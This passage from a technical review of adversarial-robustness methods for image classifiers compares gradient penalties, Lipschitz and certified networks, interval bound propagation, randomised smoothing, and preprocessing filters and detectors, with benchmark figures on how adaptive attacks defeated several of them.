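Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy falls more than eight points below its best. The reset uses the validation check that training already runs. He combined it with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. That method makes three forward passes per update and took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the fastest strong methods and about two hours for PGD. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% under AutoAttack without resets, but none of the four collapsed with resets, and they averaged 50.45%.

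Those averages overstate the benefit of resets, which happened in only one of the four runs. The other seed that had collapsed without resets did not collapse the second time, even though no reset was triggered. Pan notes that even adding measurement code can change which seeds collapse. The run that did reset is still convincing evidence that resets can help, since it finished at 50.61%, while the same run with a ten-point threshold reset one epoch later and finished at 7.94%. Resets did little for plain FGSM training, which reached 38.34%, about what weight averaging achieves alone.

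For unfamiliar data, a second attack step may be a better choice than any of these remedies. Two-step PGD needs three passes per update instead of two, and it never collapsed in Teymourian and colleagues' tests. On PathMNIST with a small network, it reached 40.84% accuracy under AutoAttack, 5.3 points above SORA, but its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 points less robust than SORA but 3.9 points more accurate on clean images.

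## Gradient penalties and Lipschitz layers

Two other kinds of defence avoid the risk of catastrophic overfitting because they generate no attacks during training. A gradient penalty trains the network to be less sensitive to small changes around each training image. Lipschitz layers limit how much the output can change relative to any change in the input, which makes it possible to prove that an image has no adversarial example within a certain distance.

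### The input-gradient penalty

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ δᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the input gradient for colour value i. With a budget of ε per value, each term can add at most ε|gᵢ|, which happens when δᵢ is as large as allowed and has the same sign as gᵢ. The loss can therefore rise by at most about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradients (the L1 norm). FGSM takes exactly this worst step.

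In the four-pixel example from the first section, the absolute gradients add up to 0.90 + 1.35 + 0.45 + 0.90 = 3.6. Multiplying this sum by 8/255 gives a predicted rise in loss of 0.113, and the actual rise was 0.12.

Instead of lowering the loss on attacked images, a gradient penalty lowers this linear estimate of the worst loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained ImageNet networks with

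0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 corrects for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network.

Gradient penalties are older than research on adversarial examples. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces them to double backpropagation, a 1992 method that penalised the sum of the squared gradients. An L1 penalty suits a per-pixel budget better than this squared penalty.

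### The second backward pass

Each weight update with a gradient penalty has four steps:

1. Run a forward pass to get the loss.
2. Run a backward pass to the pixels and add up the absolute gradients.
3. Run a second backward pass, through both earlier passes, to find how the loss and the penalty change with each weight.
4. Update the weights.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count forward and backward passes separately. Plain training needs 2 passes per update, the gradient penalty needs 5, and PGD training with three attack steps needs 8, which makes the penalty 2.5 times and PGD training 4 times as much computation as plain training. Measured times on eight V100 graphics cards closely matched these ratios, at 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds per minibatch.

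The penalty therefore takes less compute than even a short PGD attack, but 25% more than single-step adversarial training, which takes 2 units. It probably also needs more memory, as GradAlign does, because both differentiate through a gradient.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) avoids the second derivative. It finds the gradient's direction d, takes a short step of length h along it, and estimates the squared gradient norm as

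[L(x + hd) − L(x)]² / h²

This needs only two ordinary backward passes. The estimate is slightly wrong wherever the loss curves between the two points, but the paper finds that this error improves robustness, plausibly because the penalty then also depends on how the loss behaves a short distance from the image. This also makes the method closely related to single-step adversarial training.

### Results under AutoAttack

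The most robust network in the 2024 study was a Swin Transformer, which relies mainly on attention instead of convolution. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a convolutional ResNet-50 with three activation functions: ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU. These are the ImageNet results at ε = 4/255:

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
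|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Plain | 84.19% | 0.00% |
| Swin | Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% |
| Swin | Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 56.12% |
| ResNet-50, ReLU | Gradient penalty | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| ResNet-50, ReLU | Three-step PGD | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | Gradient penalty | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | Three-step PGD | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| ResNet-50, SiLU | Gradient penalty | 61.84% | 30.58% |
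| ResNet-50, SiLU | Three-step PGD | 60.58% | 33.40% |

On the Swin network, the penalty gave 92% of PGD training's robust accuracy for 63% of the time per minibatch. On ResNet-50, it failed completely with ReLU but came within three points of PGD training with either smooth activation. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the input gradient jumps too, and gradient descent cannot reliably reduce a penalty built from it. Most convolutional networks in use have ReLU activations. Replacing them in a trained ResNet-50 cut its clean accuracy to 0%, and the network needed three epochs of fine-tuning before training with the penalty. That training also broke down without an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate.

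A small gradient at the original image doesn't guarantee a small gradient nearby. *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) cites this objection, and the Swin results support it. The penalised and PGD-trained networks had similar gradients on unaltered images, but the gradient grew faster in the penalised network on the way towards an adversarial example. The penalised network also fell further behind in robust accuracy as the perturbation budget grew, trailing by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 recovered 0.9 points of robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

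On the same Swin network, single-step FGSM training with a random start was 0.8 points less robust than the penalty at epoch 43, just before the FGSM training collapsed. By epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Training with the penalty did not collapse, which may justify its slightly higher overhead on a network where single-step training is unstable.

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM looks like a better choice than the gradient penalty. After 300 epochs at ε = 8/255, the penalty gave a small ResNet 77.74% clean accuracy and 39.60% under AutoAttack. Three-step PGD training, a weak baseline, reached 69.81% and 42.05%, which made it about 2.5 points more robust than the penalty. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, N-FGSM was about eight points more robust than the penalty, with similar clean accuracy and about a quarter of the compute, on a similar network and presumably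 at the same perturbation budget.

### Masked gradients and weak penalties

A network can reduce a penalty on the loss gradient without becoming more robust, because scaling up its scores shrinks the gradient. The same masking causes PGD attacks that use cross-entropy to fail.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks that make gradient masking unlikely in their Swin network. They used AutoAttack, which includes losses that ignore the scale of the network's scores, and doubling the number of steps in its gradient attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. Adversarial images transferred from the PGD-trained network left accuracy at 63.59%, while a direct PGD attack reduced it to 54%. Accuracy also fell smoothly to zero as the perturbation budget grew. These tests were not independent, but they are much stronger than those behind most earlier penalties.

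Another experiment shows how a network can satisfy a gradient penalty without becoming robust. The training objective rewarded gradients concentrated on the edges of objects. When the reward used only the gradient's absolute size, the network learned gradients that changed sign rapidly from pixel to pixel, and gained no robustness. A network trained with a reward that also took the sign into account reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack and 76.80% clean accuracy.

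**Jacobian penalties** avoid the scaling loophole by penalising the derivatives of the class scores instead of those of the loss. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every class score with respect to every colour value, and the usual penalty is the sum of their squares. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) adds the penalty after ordinary training, so the method can start from an existing network. The paper reports high robustness, but its tests used FGSM and two other attacks, all of which are older than PGD training.

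The plain Jacobian penalty gives little protection against stronger attacks. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested it on CIFAR-10 at three strengths. The strongest setting lowered clean accuracy to 63.5% and reached only 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a PGD-trained network had 66% clean accuracy and 27.5% under AutoAttack. Gomes found no clear sign of gradient masking in the penalised networks, where PGD was more effective than a query attack, as expected without masking. He did find masking in a network trained with gradient clipping, which limits the size of weight updates. That network's accuracy was 54% under FGSM and 0% under AutoAttack.

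Another Jacobian-based defence had a reported robust accuracy of 15.5%, which Croce and Hein reduced to 0.26%. Gradient attacks caused nearly all of the drop, while accuracy under Square Attack alone was 71.43%. Gradient masking would usually make gradient attacks less effective than Square Attack, so the original evaluation probably used too weak an attack.

**Curvature penalties** limit how much the input gradient changes over a short distance, which addresses the objection that a small gradient at one point is little evidence of robustness. They held up better against AutoAttack, which lowered the robust accuracy of two such CIFAR-10 networks from 41.4% to 38.50% and from 36.3% to 33.70%. A network trained with a related penalty, which searches for the point near each image where the loss is least linear, kept its reported 52.81%. Its designers had already attacked it with 180 restarts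 of 200 steps each.

The drawback of curvature penalties is slow training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which studies the stability of explanations for a network's decisions, found that training with explicit curvature penalties took about four times as long as standard training. That is no faster than the three-step PGD training in the 2024 study.

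### The certified radius

A Lipschitz constant limits a network's reaction to every possible change. Let F(x) be the list of class scores for image x. F has Lipschitz constant L if, for every pair of images,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

Here L is the Lipschitz constant, not the loss it stood for above. The double bars with a 2 mean L2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If L = 1, the scores can never change by more than the image does, measured in L2 distance.

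This leads to a guarantee in three steps:

1. Let the margin m be the top score minus the runner-up's score. An attack has to bring the margin to zero to change the answer.
2. Suppose the scores move by a total distance D. The margin falls fastest when the top score drops by D/√2 and the runner-up rises by D/√2, so it can fall by at most √2 · D.
3. A perturbation of L2 length r moves the scores by at most L · r, so the margin falls by at most √2 · L · r. The answer cannot change if r is smaller than m / (√2 · L).

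The certified radius is the margin between the top two class scores divided by √2·L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose a network with L = 1 gives its top three classes scores of 2.1, 1.8 and 0.5. The margin is 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3/1.414 = 0.212, or 54/255. The image is certified at a radius of 36/255 but not at 72/255.

Computing the certificate takes one forward pass, a subtraction and a division. If L is correct, no attack within the radius, known or future, can change the prediction. The prediction may still be wrong, however, even if its certified radius is large. The usual measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper limit.

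A large margin does not show that a network is robust unless its Lipschitz constant L is also known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 removed it. A network with L = 1 had a much smaller margin but a certified radius of 0.24.

### Building layers that cannot expand distances

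The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear or convolutional layer, the constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. The product grows quickly in an ordinary network. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give a bound of about 3,300, which makes the certified radius too small to be useful. The true constant is probably much lower, because successive layers seldom stretch the same direction most, but computing it exactly is impractical.

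Designers therefore keep each layer's constant at 1. Most aim for orthogonal layers, which preserve every distance, since layers that shrink distances would also shrink the margins. ReLU has a constant of 1 but discards negative values, so many of these networks use an activation that sorts pairs of values instead. Designers keep the layers at or near orthogonality in three ways:

- **A penalty during training.** The loss includes ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero when the weight matrix W is orthogonal. This is simple, but the weights end up only close to orthogonal, so the bound of 1 isn't strict.
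- **A formula inside the layer.** Training adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula turns them into weights with a constant of at most 1. The formula runs in every forward pass during training. Afterwards the defender can usually store the resulting weights.
- **A special optimiser.** Every update moves the weights from one orthogonal matrix to another. Brau and colleagues know of no version that works directly on convolutional filters.

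Inference can be slow even with stored weights. Several methods apply their formula to the image's spatial frequencies, so each layer needs a Fourier transform and its inverse. *LipKernel* (2024) found two such methods roughly 100 to 1,000 times slower than its own layers, which use ordinary filters. The Fourier-based layers took from about 10 milliseconds to over 10 seconds, and most were too slow for a camera with 33 milliseconds per frame.

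A network with L = 1 can still have tiny margins, so training has to enlarge them. One suitable loss is max(0, √2 · ε − m), where m is now the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. This loss reaches zero once the network certifies the image at radius ε. Training with a larger ε generally lowers clean accuracy.

### Certified accuracy and its price

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) compared their network with several earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, including the convolutional networks Cayley, AOL and BRONet. LipNeXt replaces convolution with one-pixel shifts of some channels, followed by orthogonal matrices, so that the special optimiser can train it.

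| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
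| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

An undefended network reaches about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 13 points more than the best convolutional entry trained without generated images. AOL has the lowest clean accuracy but the best certified accuracy at radius 108/255 among entries trained without generated images, which shows how strongly the results depend on the radius chosen for training. BRONet gains more from generated images than LipNeXt gains from a fourfold increase in size. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy.

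Certified accuracy is lower than the accuracy adversarially trained networks keep under attack, for the same kind of perturbation. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had 88.67% clean accuracy and kept 67.68% under AutoAttack at an L2 radius of 0.5. The best certified accuracy without generated images is 49.0%, at the smaller radius of 0.42. Some of the uncertified images may have no adversarial example within the radius, but the certificate is too conservative to prove it.

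The accuracy loss is larger on ImageNet. BRONet has 49.3% clean accuracy and 37.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, while a plainly trained ResNet-50 has about 76% clean accuracy. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports 42.1% and 26.3% for a smaller convolutional network trained for robustness. LipNeXt reaches 57.0% and 41.2%, but with two billion parameters. At a radius of 1, its best version has 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy.

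On eight H100 graphics cards, BRONet took 10.5 minutes per ImageNet epoch and a one-billion-parameter LipNeXt took 8.9. BRONet is slower largely because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which prevent it from fully using fast low-precision hardware. Hu and colleagues give no time for an undefended network of the same size, so the overhead over plain training is unclear. The networks are also large for CIFAR-10, where a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so they need more computation at inference.

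A valid certificate saves a buyer testing time by making adaptive attacks unnecessary within its radius, but the software still needs checking. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's largest singular value, approaches that value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of one published certifier that exposed exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Attacking a few hundred certified images takes little computation, and a single success within the certified radius proves that something is wrong.

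### L2 certificates and per-pixel budgets

An L2 radius of 36/255 is much smaller than a per-pixel budget of 8/255, despite the larger number. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels gives a perturbation of L2 length 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius of 0.141. If the attacker changes every value equally, the certificate covers only 36/√3,072 = 0.65 brightness levels, less than the smallest possible change in an 8-bit image, which is one level. A radius of 108/255 covers 1.95 levels.

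The certificate is more useful against changes to a few values than against changes spread across the whole image. A radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 levels to one value, or of eight levels to each of 20 values. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, even a radius of 1 covers only 0.66 levels per value if all the values change equally.

A Lipschitz network may still resist many attacks at 8/255, but only an attack such as AutoAttack can test that. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) extends the radius formula to other distance measures, including the largest change to any one value. The layers would then need small constants under that measure, but an orthogonal layer with n inputs can have a constant as high as √n. This can shrink the certificate by the same factor that made the L2 certificate so small.

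### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) suits per-pixel budgets better because it starts from them. It gives each colour value a range, from ε below to ε above, then calculates the resulting range of every value in the next layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the rule for a linear layer. The centre of the new range is the layer's output for the old centres, and its half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

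For pixels of 0.4 and 0.2, each uncertain by 0.1, and weights of 2 and −3, the output interval has a centre of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and a half-width of 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The output therefore lies between −0.3 and 0.7, which ReLU narrows to between 0 and 0.7. If the correct class has the highest score at the last layer even in the worst case, no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. Tracking a centre and a half-width takes roughly twice the arithmetic of a normal forward pass.

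Interval bound propagation (IBP) often gives ranges that are too wide because it ignores dependencies between values. If two neurons both copy a pixel that lies between 0.3 and 0.5, their difference is always zero, but IBP gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up from layer to layer. IBP training therefore minimises the worst-case loss over the final ranges, which favours weights that keep them narrow.

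*CTBENCH* (2024) measured what this achieves on handwritten digits:

| Per-pixel budget | Training | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | about 0% | 98.97% |
| 0.1 | IBP | 98.87% | 98.26% | 98.27% |
| 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | about 0% | 93.83% |
| 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 93.80% | 94.30% |

The PGD-trained networks are robust too, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. At the larger budget, IBP matched PGD training under attack and lost less than one point of clean accuracy. Digits are an easy case, however. Their pixels are mostly pure black or white, so a network loses little by ignoring small changes in brightness. The loss will probably be larger on photographs.

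### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier without changing its layers. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top two classes would win shares p_A and p_B of all possible votes, the certified L2 radius is

(σ/2) · [Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Brau and colleagues point out that this is also a Lipschitz guarantee, because averaging over noise limits how quickly the shares can change as the image moves. As *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, the guarantee holds when the top class has more than half the votes.

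The certifier can't classify every possible noisy copy of an image, so it estimates p_A from a sample and allows for sampling error, which is why smoothing needs so many passes. Suppose every sampled copy gets the same answer, σ = 0.25, and the certifier accepts a 0.1% risk of error. With 100 copies, it can conclude that p_A is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375. With 10,000 copies, p_A is at least 0.9993 and the radius is 0.80. Hu and colleagues report that smoothing usually requires thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, and that most evaluations therefore use no more than 1,000 test images.

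The base classifier also has to work on noisy images. Denoised smoothing puts a denoising network in front of an existing classifier so that the classifier can be used unchanged. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that diffusion models give the best results as denoisers. It also finds that errors in their noise estimates slightly distort the images passed to the classifier, which then needs extra training. The denoiser also has to run on every noisy copy of an image. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) timed one such method using 10,000 noisy copies of a single ImageNet image. It reports better results than classical smoothing, with a fraction of the computation that the denoising method needed.

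The laboratory from the first section has 5,000 scans a week, and each pass takes 10 milliseconds. Certifying each scan with 10,000 copies would take 139 hours of computing a week, even without a denoiser. A Lipschitz network of the same speed would take 50 seconds a week.

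## Filters, noise and detectors applied to the input

A preprocessing defence changes the image before the network classifies it and leaves the network's weights unchanged. Adversarial perturbations are often fine patterns, so rounding pixel values, blurring the image or adding noise might erase them while the object stays recognisable. Most of these defences need little or no training, and they add far less computation than randomised smoothing, which needs thousands of passes through the network. However, most have failed against attackers who knew about them.

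### Rounding, compressing and smoothing

**Bit-depth reduction** rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. To keep b bits, the defender scales the value to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by 2^b − 1, rounds the result and divides by 2^b − 1. With four bits, the 256 possible values become 16, spaced 17 apart, and a value of 100 becomes 102.

Rounding pixel values to four bits removes many small changes but enlarges those that cross a rounding boundary. For example, a pixel with value 100 rounds to 102, as does every value from 94 to 110, so changes within that range disappear. But if an attacker darkens the pixel by seven, to 93, it rounds to 85, and the network's input changes by 17. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to eight can push 240 of the 256 possible values across a boundary.

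**JPEG compression** splits the image into 8 × 8 pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most heavily for the fine ones. **Median filtering** replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood. **Non-local means** averages similar patches from a wider area.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested several of these filters on up to eleven attacks by an attacker who did not know about the filter:

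| Filter | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 2.27% | 69.70% | 2.78% |
| Five bits | 94.55% | 20.55% | 69.40% | 30.56% |
| Four bits | 93.11% | 44.82% | 68.00% | 52.11% |
| Median, 2 × 2 | 89.29% | 77.27% | 65.40% | 68.11% |
| Non-local means | 91.18% | 53.00% | 65.40% | 57.11% |

The attacks used only images that the network had classified correctly, which is why one accuracy figure for attacked images is higher than the figure for clean images beside it.

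These averages overstate how well the filters work, because many of the attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and a filter easily removes such a change. The filters did much worse on FGSM images with changes of about four levels, half the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 21% of these images correctly with the four-bit filter and 38% with the median filter.

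Rounding needs only a few operations per colour value, and Xu and colleagues describe it as adding almost no overhead. A small median filter sorts a few values for each pixel. Non-local means takes more computation because it searches for matching patches. The larger drawback of smoothing is reduced accuracy on clean images, which fell by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the median filter.

### What informed attackers did to the filters

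In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression and two heavier methods. Total variance minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smooth reconstruction, while image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks, where the attacker knows the network but not the defence, and 90% of strong black-box attacks. They attributed this to the randomness of the two heavier methods and their lack of usable gradients.

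Athalye and colleagues overcame both obstacles with the techniques described earlier. They replaced rounding and JPEG compression with the identity function on the backward pass (BPDA), averaged gradients over random crops (EOT), and combined both techniques against total variance minimisation and quilting. The strongest defence had kept more than 60% accuracy in the original tests. The new attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered, and made the network output a class chosen in advance for every image. Quilting may resist attacks better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

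JPEG compression can fail even against an ordinary attack. Stalder and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with JPEG compression at quality 25. The network had 70.0% accuracy on clean images but only 0.6% under a ten-step APGD attack.

The median filter did no better against an attacker who knew about it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, included a 2 × 2 median filter in the model they attacked and fooled the classifier on every CIFAR-10 image they tried. The average L2 length of the perturbation was 0.205, compared with 0.214 for a network with no filter, so the filter did not make the attack any harder. It also reduced accuracy on clean images.

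PixelDefend, a more elaborate filter, replaces the image with a nearby one that is more probable under a generative model. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

### Detecting an attack by comparing predictions

Xu and colleagues did not recommend using a filter alone. Their defence, feature squeezing, is a detector that compares the network's predictions before and after filtering:

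1. Classify the original image and keep the list of class probabilities.
2. Classify one or more filtered copies.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its probabilities and the original's. The sum lies between 0 and 2.
4. Reject the image if the largest of these sums exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, return the prediction for the original.

The defender sets the threshold so that no more than 5% of a sample of clean images exceed it. This doesn't require adversarial examples or training the network.

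| Dataset | Filters | Passes per image | Threshold | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 3 | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 4 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 4 | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The thresholds for photographs are high enough that an attacked image can pass even when filtering changes the predicted class. Suppose the network gives an attacked image a probability of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", and gives the filtered copy 0.4 and 0.6. The absolute differences add up to 1.0, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold, so the detector accepts the image as a dog. The detector caught only 21% of successful FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, although FGSM is one of the simplest attacks.

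Four passes can be too slow for a device. A camera whose network takes 25 milliseconds per pass would need about 100 milliseconds per frame, unless it can process the four versions in parallel. The laboratory's 5,000 weekly scans would need only 200 seconds of computation. But at the ImageNet false-alarm rate, the detector would reject about 417 legitimate scans a week, and someone would have to look at them.

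He et al. then attacked a version of this detector, using full knowledge of how it worked. They ran two copies of the network, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and followed the gradients of both. Rounding provides no gradient, so they checked the rounded copy of the image after each step and restarted from random points. They kept only images that the network misclassified and the detector accepted.

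| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Images fooled | Average L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.214 |
| Three-bit rounding | 100% | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 | 100% | 0.205 |
| Detector using both filters | 100% | 0.601 |

A change of length 0.601, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by less than three brightness levels. The detector also rated the attacked images as more normal than clean images, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225.

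Oddly, the combined detector took less distortion to defeat than rounding alone. An adversarial image that passes the detector is nearly always misclassified after rounding too, so the same images would have worked against rounding alone. The 0.945 figure for rounding probably reflects a poor search, and a better attack would need less distortion.

Xu and colleagues responded with their own tests on handwritten digits. They used a different network and a much stricter threshold than He and colleagues had, and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68%. When they limited the change in each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the rate fell to 1%. With no limit on the perturbation, making the rounding cutoff random reduced the rate to 17%, but an attack on three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%.

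This reply is weaker than it looks because the attack minimised the L2 norm of its perturbations, and Xu and colleagues clipped them to the per-pixel limit afterwards. An attack designed for that limit would spread its changes differently and should succeed more often. Digits also suit the defence unusually well because their pixels are mostly black or white. Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where their thresholds are about 400 times looser.

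Combining several detectors helps little if the same images evade them all. He et al. combined three detectors designed by other teams: one trained on images, one trained on the network's internal values, and one that measures how unusual those values are. Evading all three on CIFAR-10 raised the average L2 length of the perturbation only from 0.11 to 0.18. Attacks built for one detector often worked on another, and 92% of the images that evaded the detector trained on internal values also evaded the one that measures how unusual those values are.

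### Random preprocessing

Random resizing gives the attacker a different target on every run. One well-known version enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame. The frame has 23% more pixels than the original, so a convolutional network needs roughly 23% more arithmetic per image.

The defence chooses from 12,528 combinations of image size and position. Its designers attacked a small fixed set of them, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled new combinations at each step of their attack instead of trying them all. This reduced accuracy to 0.0% at ε = 0.031, even when an attack counted only if the classifier was wrong all ten times.

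Even that averaging was mostly unnecessary. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated several attacks with a single random draw per step:

| Defence | Averaged attack | Success | Single-draw PGD | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | 1,000 steps × 30 draws | 100% | 1,000 steps | 99.0% |
| Random resizing | 1,000 steps × 30 draws | 100% | 200 steps | 100% |
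| Random rotation, up to 90° either way | 10 steps × 5 draws | 100% | 50 steps | 100% |

PGD takes many small steps, and the defence makes a new random draw at each one, so errors in individual gradients partly cancel over the run. Averaging gradients over several draws within each step helps only when the randomness is strong. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 (half the full brightness range) and 1,000 gradient computations per image, averaging over ten draws raised the success rate of a targeted attack on ImageNet from 34.8% to 40.3%.

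Strong random transformations reduce accuracy on clean images, so the defender trains the network on randomly transformed images to make its predictions less sensitive to the transformations. Once the predictions are completely insensitive to them, the defence no longer affects the attacker either.

Gao and colleagues prove this for a classifier with one input. Images of the two classes have values drawn from normal distributions centred at −1 and +1, both with standard deviation 1, and the classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

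| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Majority vote over many noisy copies | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The defence never increases the share of all images classified correctly under attack. The last column shows a gain, until the vote cancels out the noise, because it uses Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness. That measure excludes images that the noisy classifier already gets wrong without an attack. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a published figure counts all test images or only those that the classifier got right before the attack.

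Experiments on real networks showed the same conflict. Gao and colleagues put BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of image transformations, in front of an ordinary network, which made the network hard to attack but less accurate on clean images. After they fine-tuned the network on transformed images, clean accuracy rose above 90%, but the attacks' success rate rose to nearly 100%. They tested up to six transformations at a time, not the full 25 that BaRT uses. Another team had already broken the full version with a more complicated attack. Networks fine-tuned on Gaussian noise also became easier to attack, though they kept some protection.

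### Noise followed by repeated bilateral filtering

Stalder and colleagues add Gaussian noise to every colour value and then pass the image through a bilateral filter many times, during both training and inference. The noise has a variance of 0.032, which is a standard deviation of 46 brightness levels, far more than the attacker's eight levels.

A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to neighbours that are farther away or differ more in colour:

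weight = exp(−distance² / 2σ_s²) × exp(−colour difference² / 2σ_r²)

On the first pass, σ_r is 0.1, or 25.5 levels. In a greyscale image, a neighbour that differs by eight levels keeps 95% of its weight, while one that differs by 100 levels keeps less than 0.1%. The filter therefore smooths small variations within a surface but preserves strong edges.

The argument for combining a filter with random noise depends on the shape of the region of images that fool the network. If that region is a thin strand reaching close to the original image, a filter may not remove the attack, but random noise will probably move the image out of the strand. Noise may not be enough if the region is thick and lies near the edge of the perturbation budget, but the filter can then bring the image back out. This analysis assumes an ideal filter that leaves clean images unchanged, which no real filter does.

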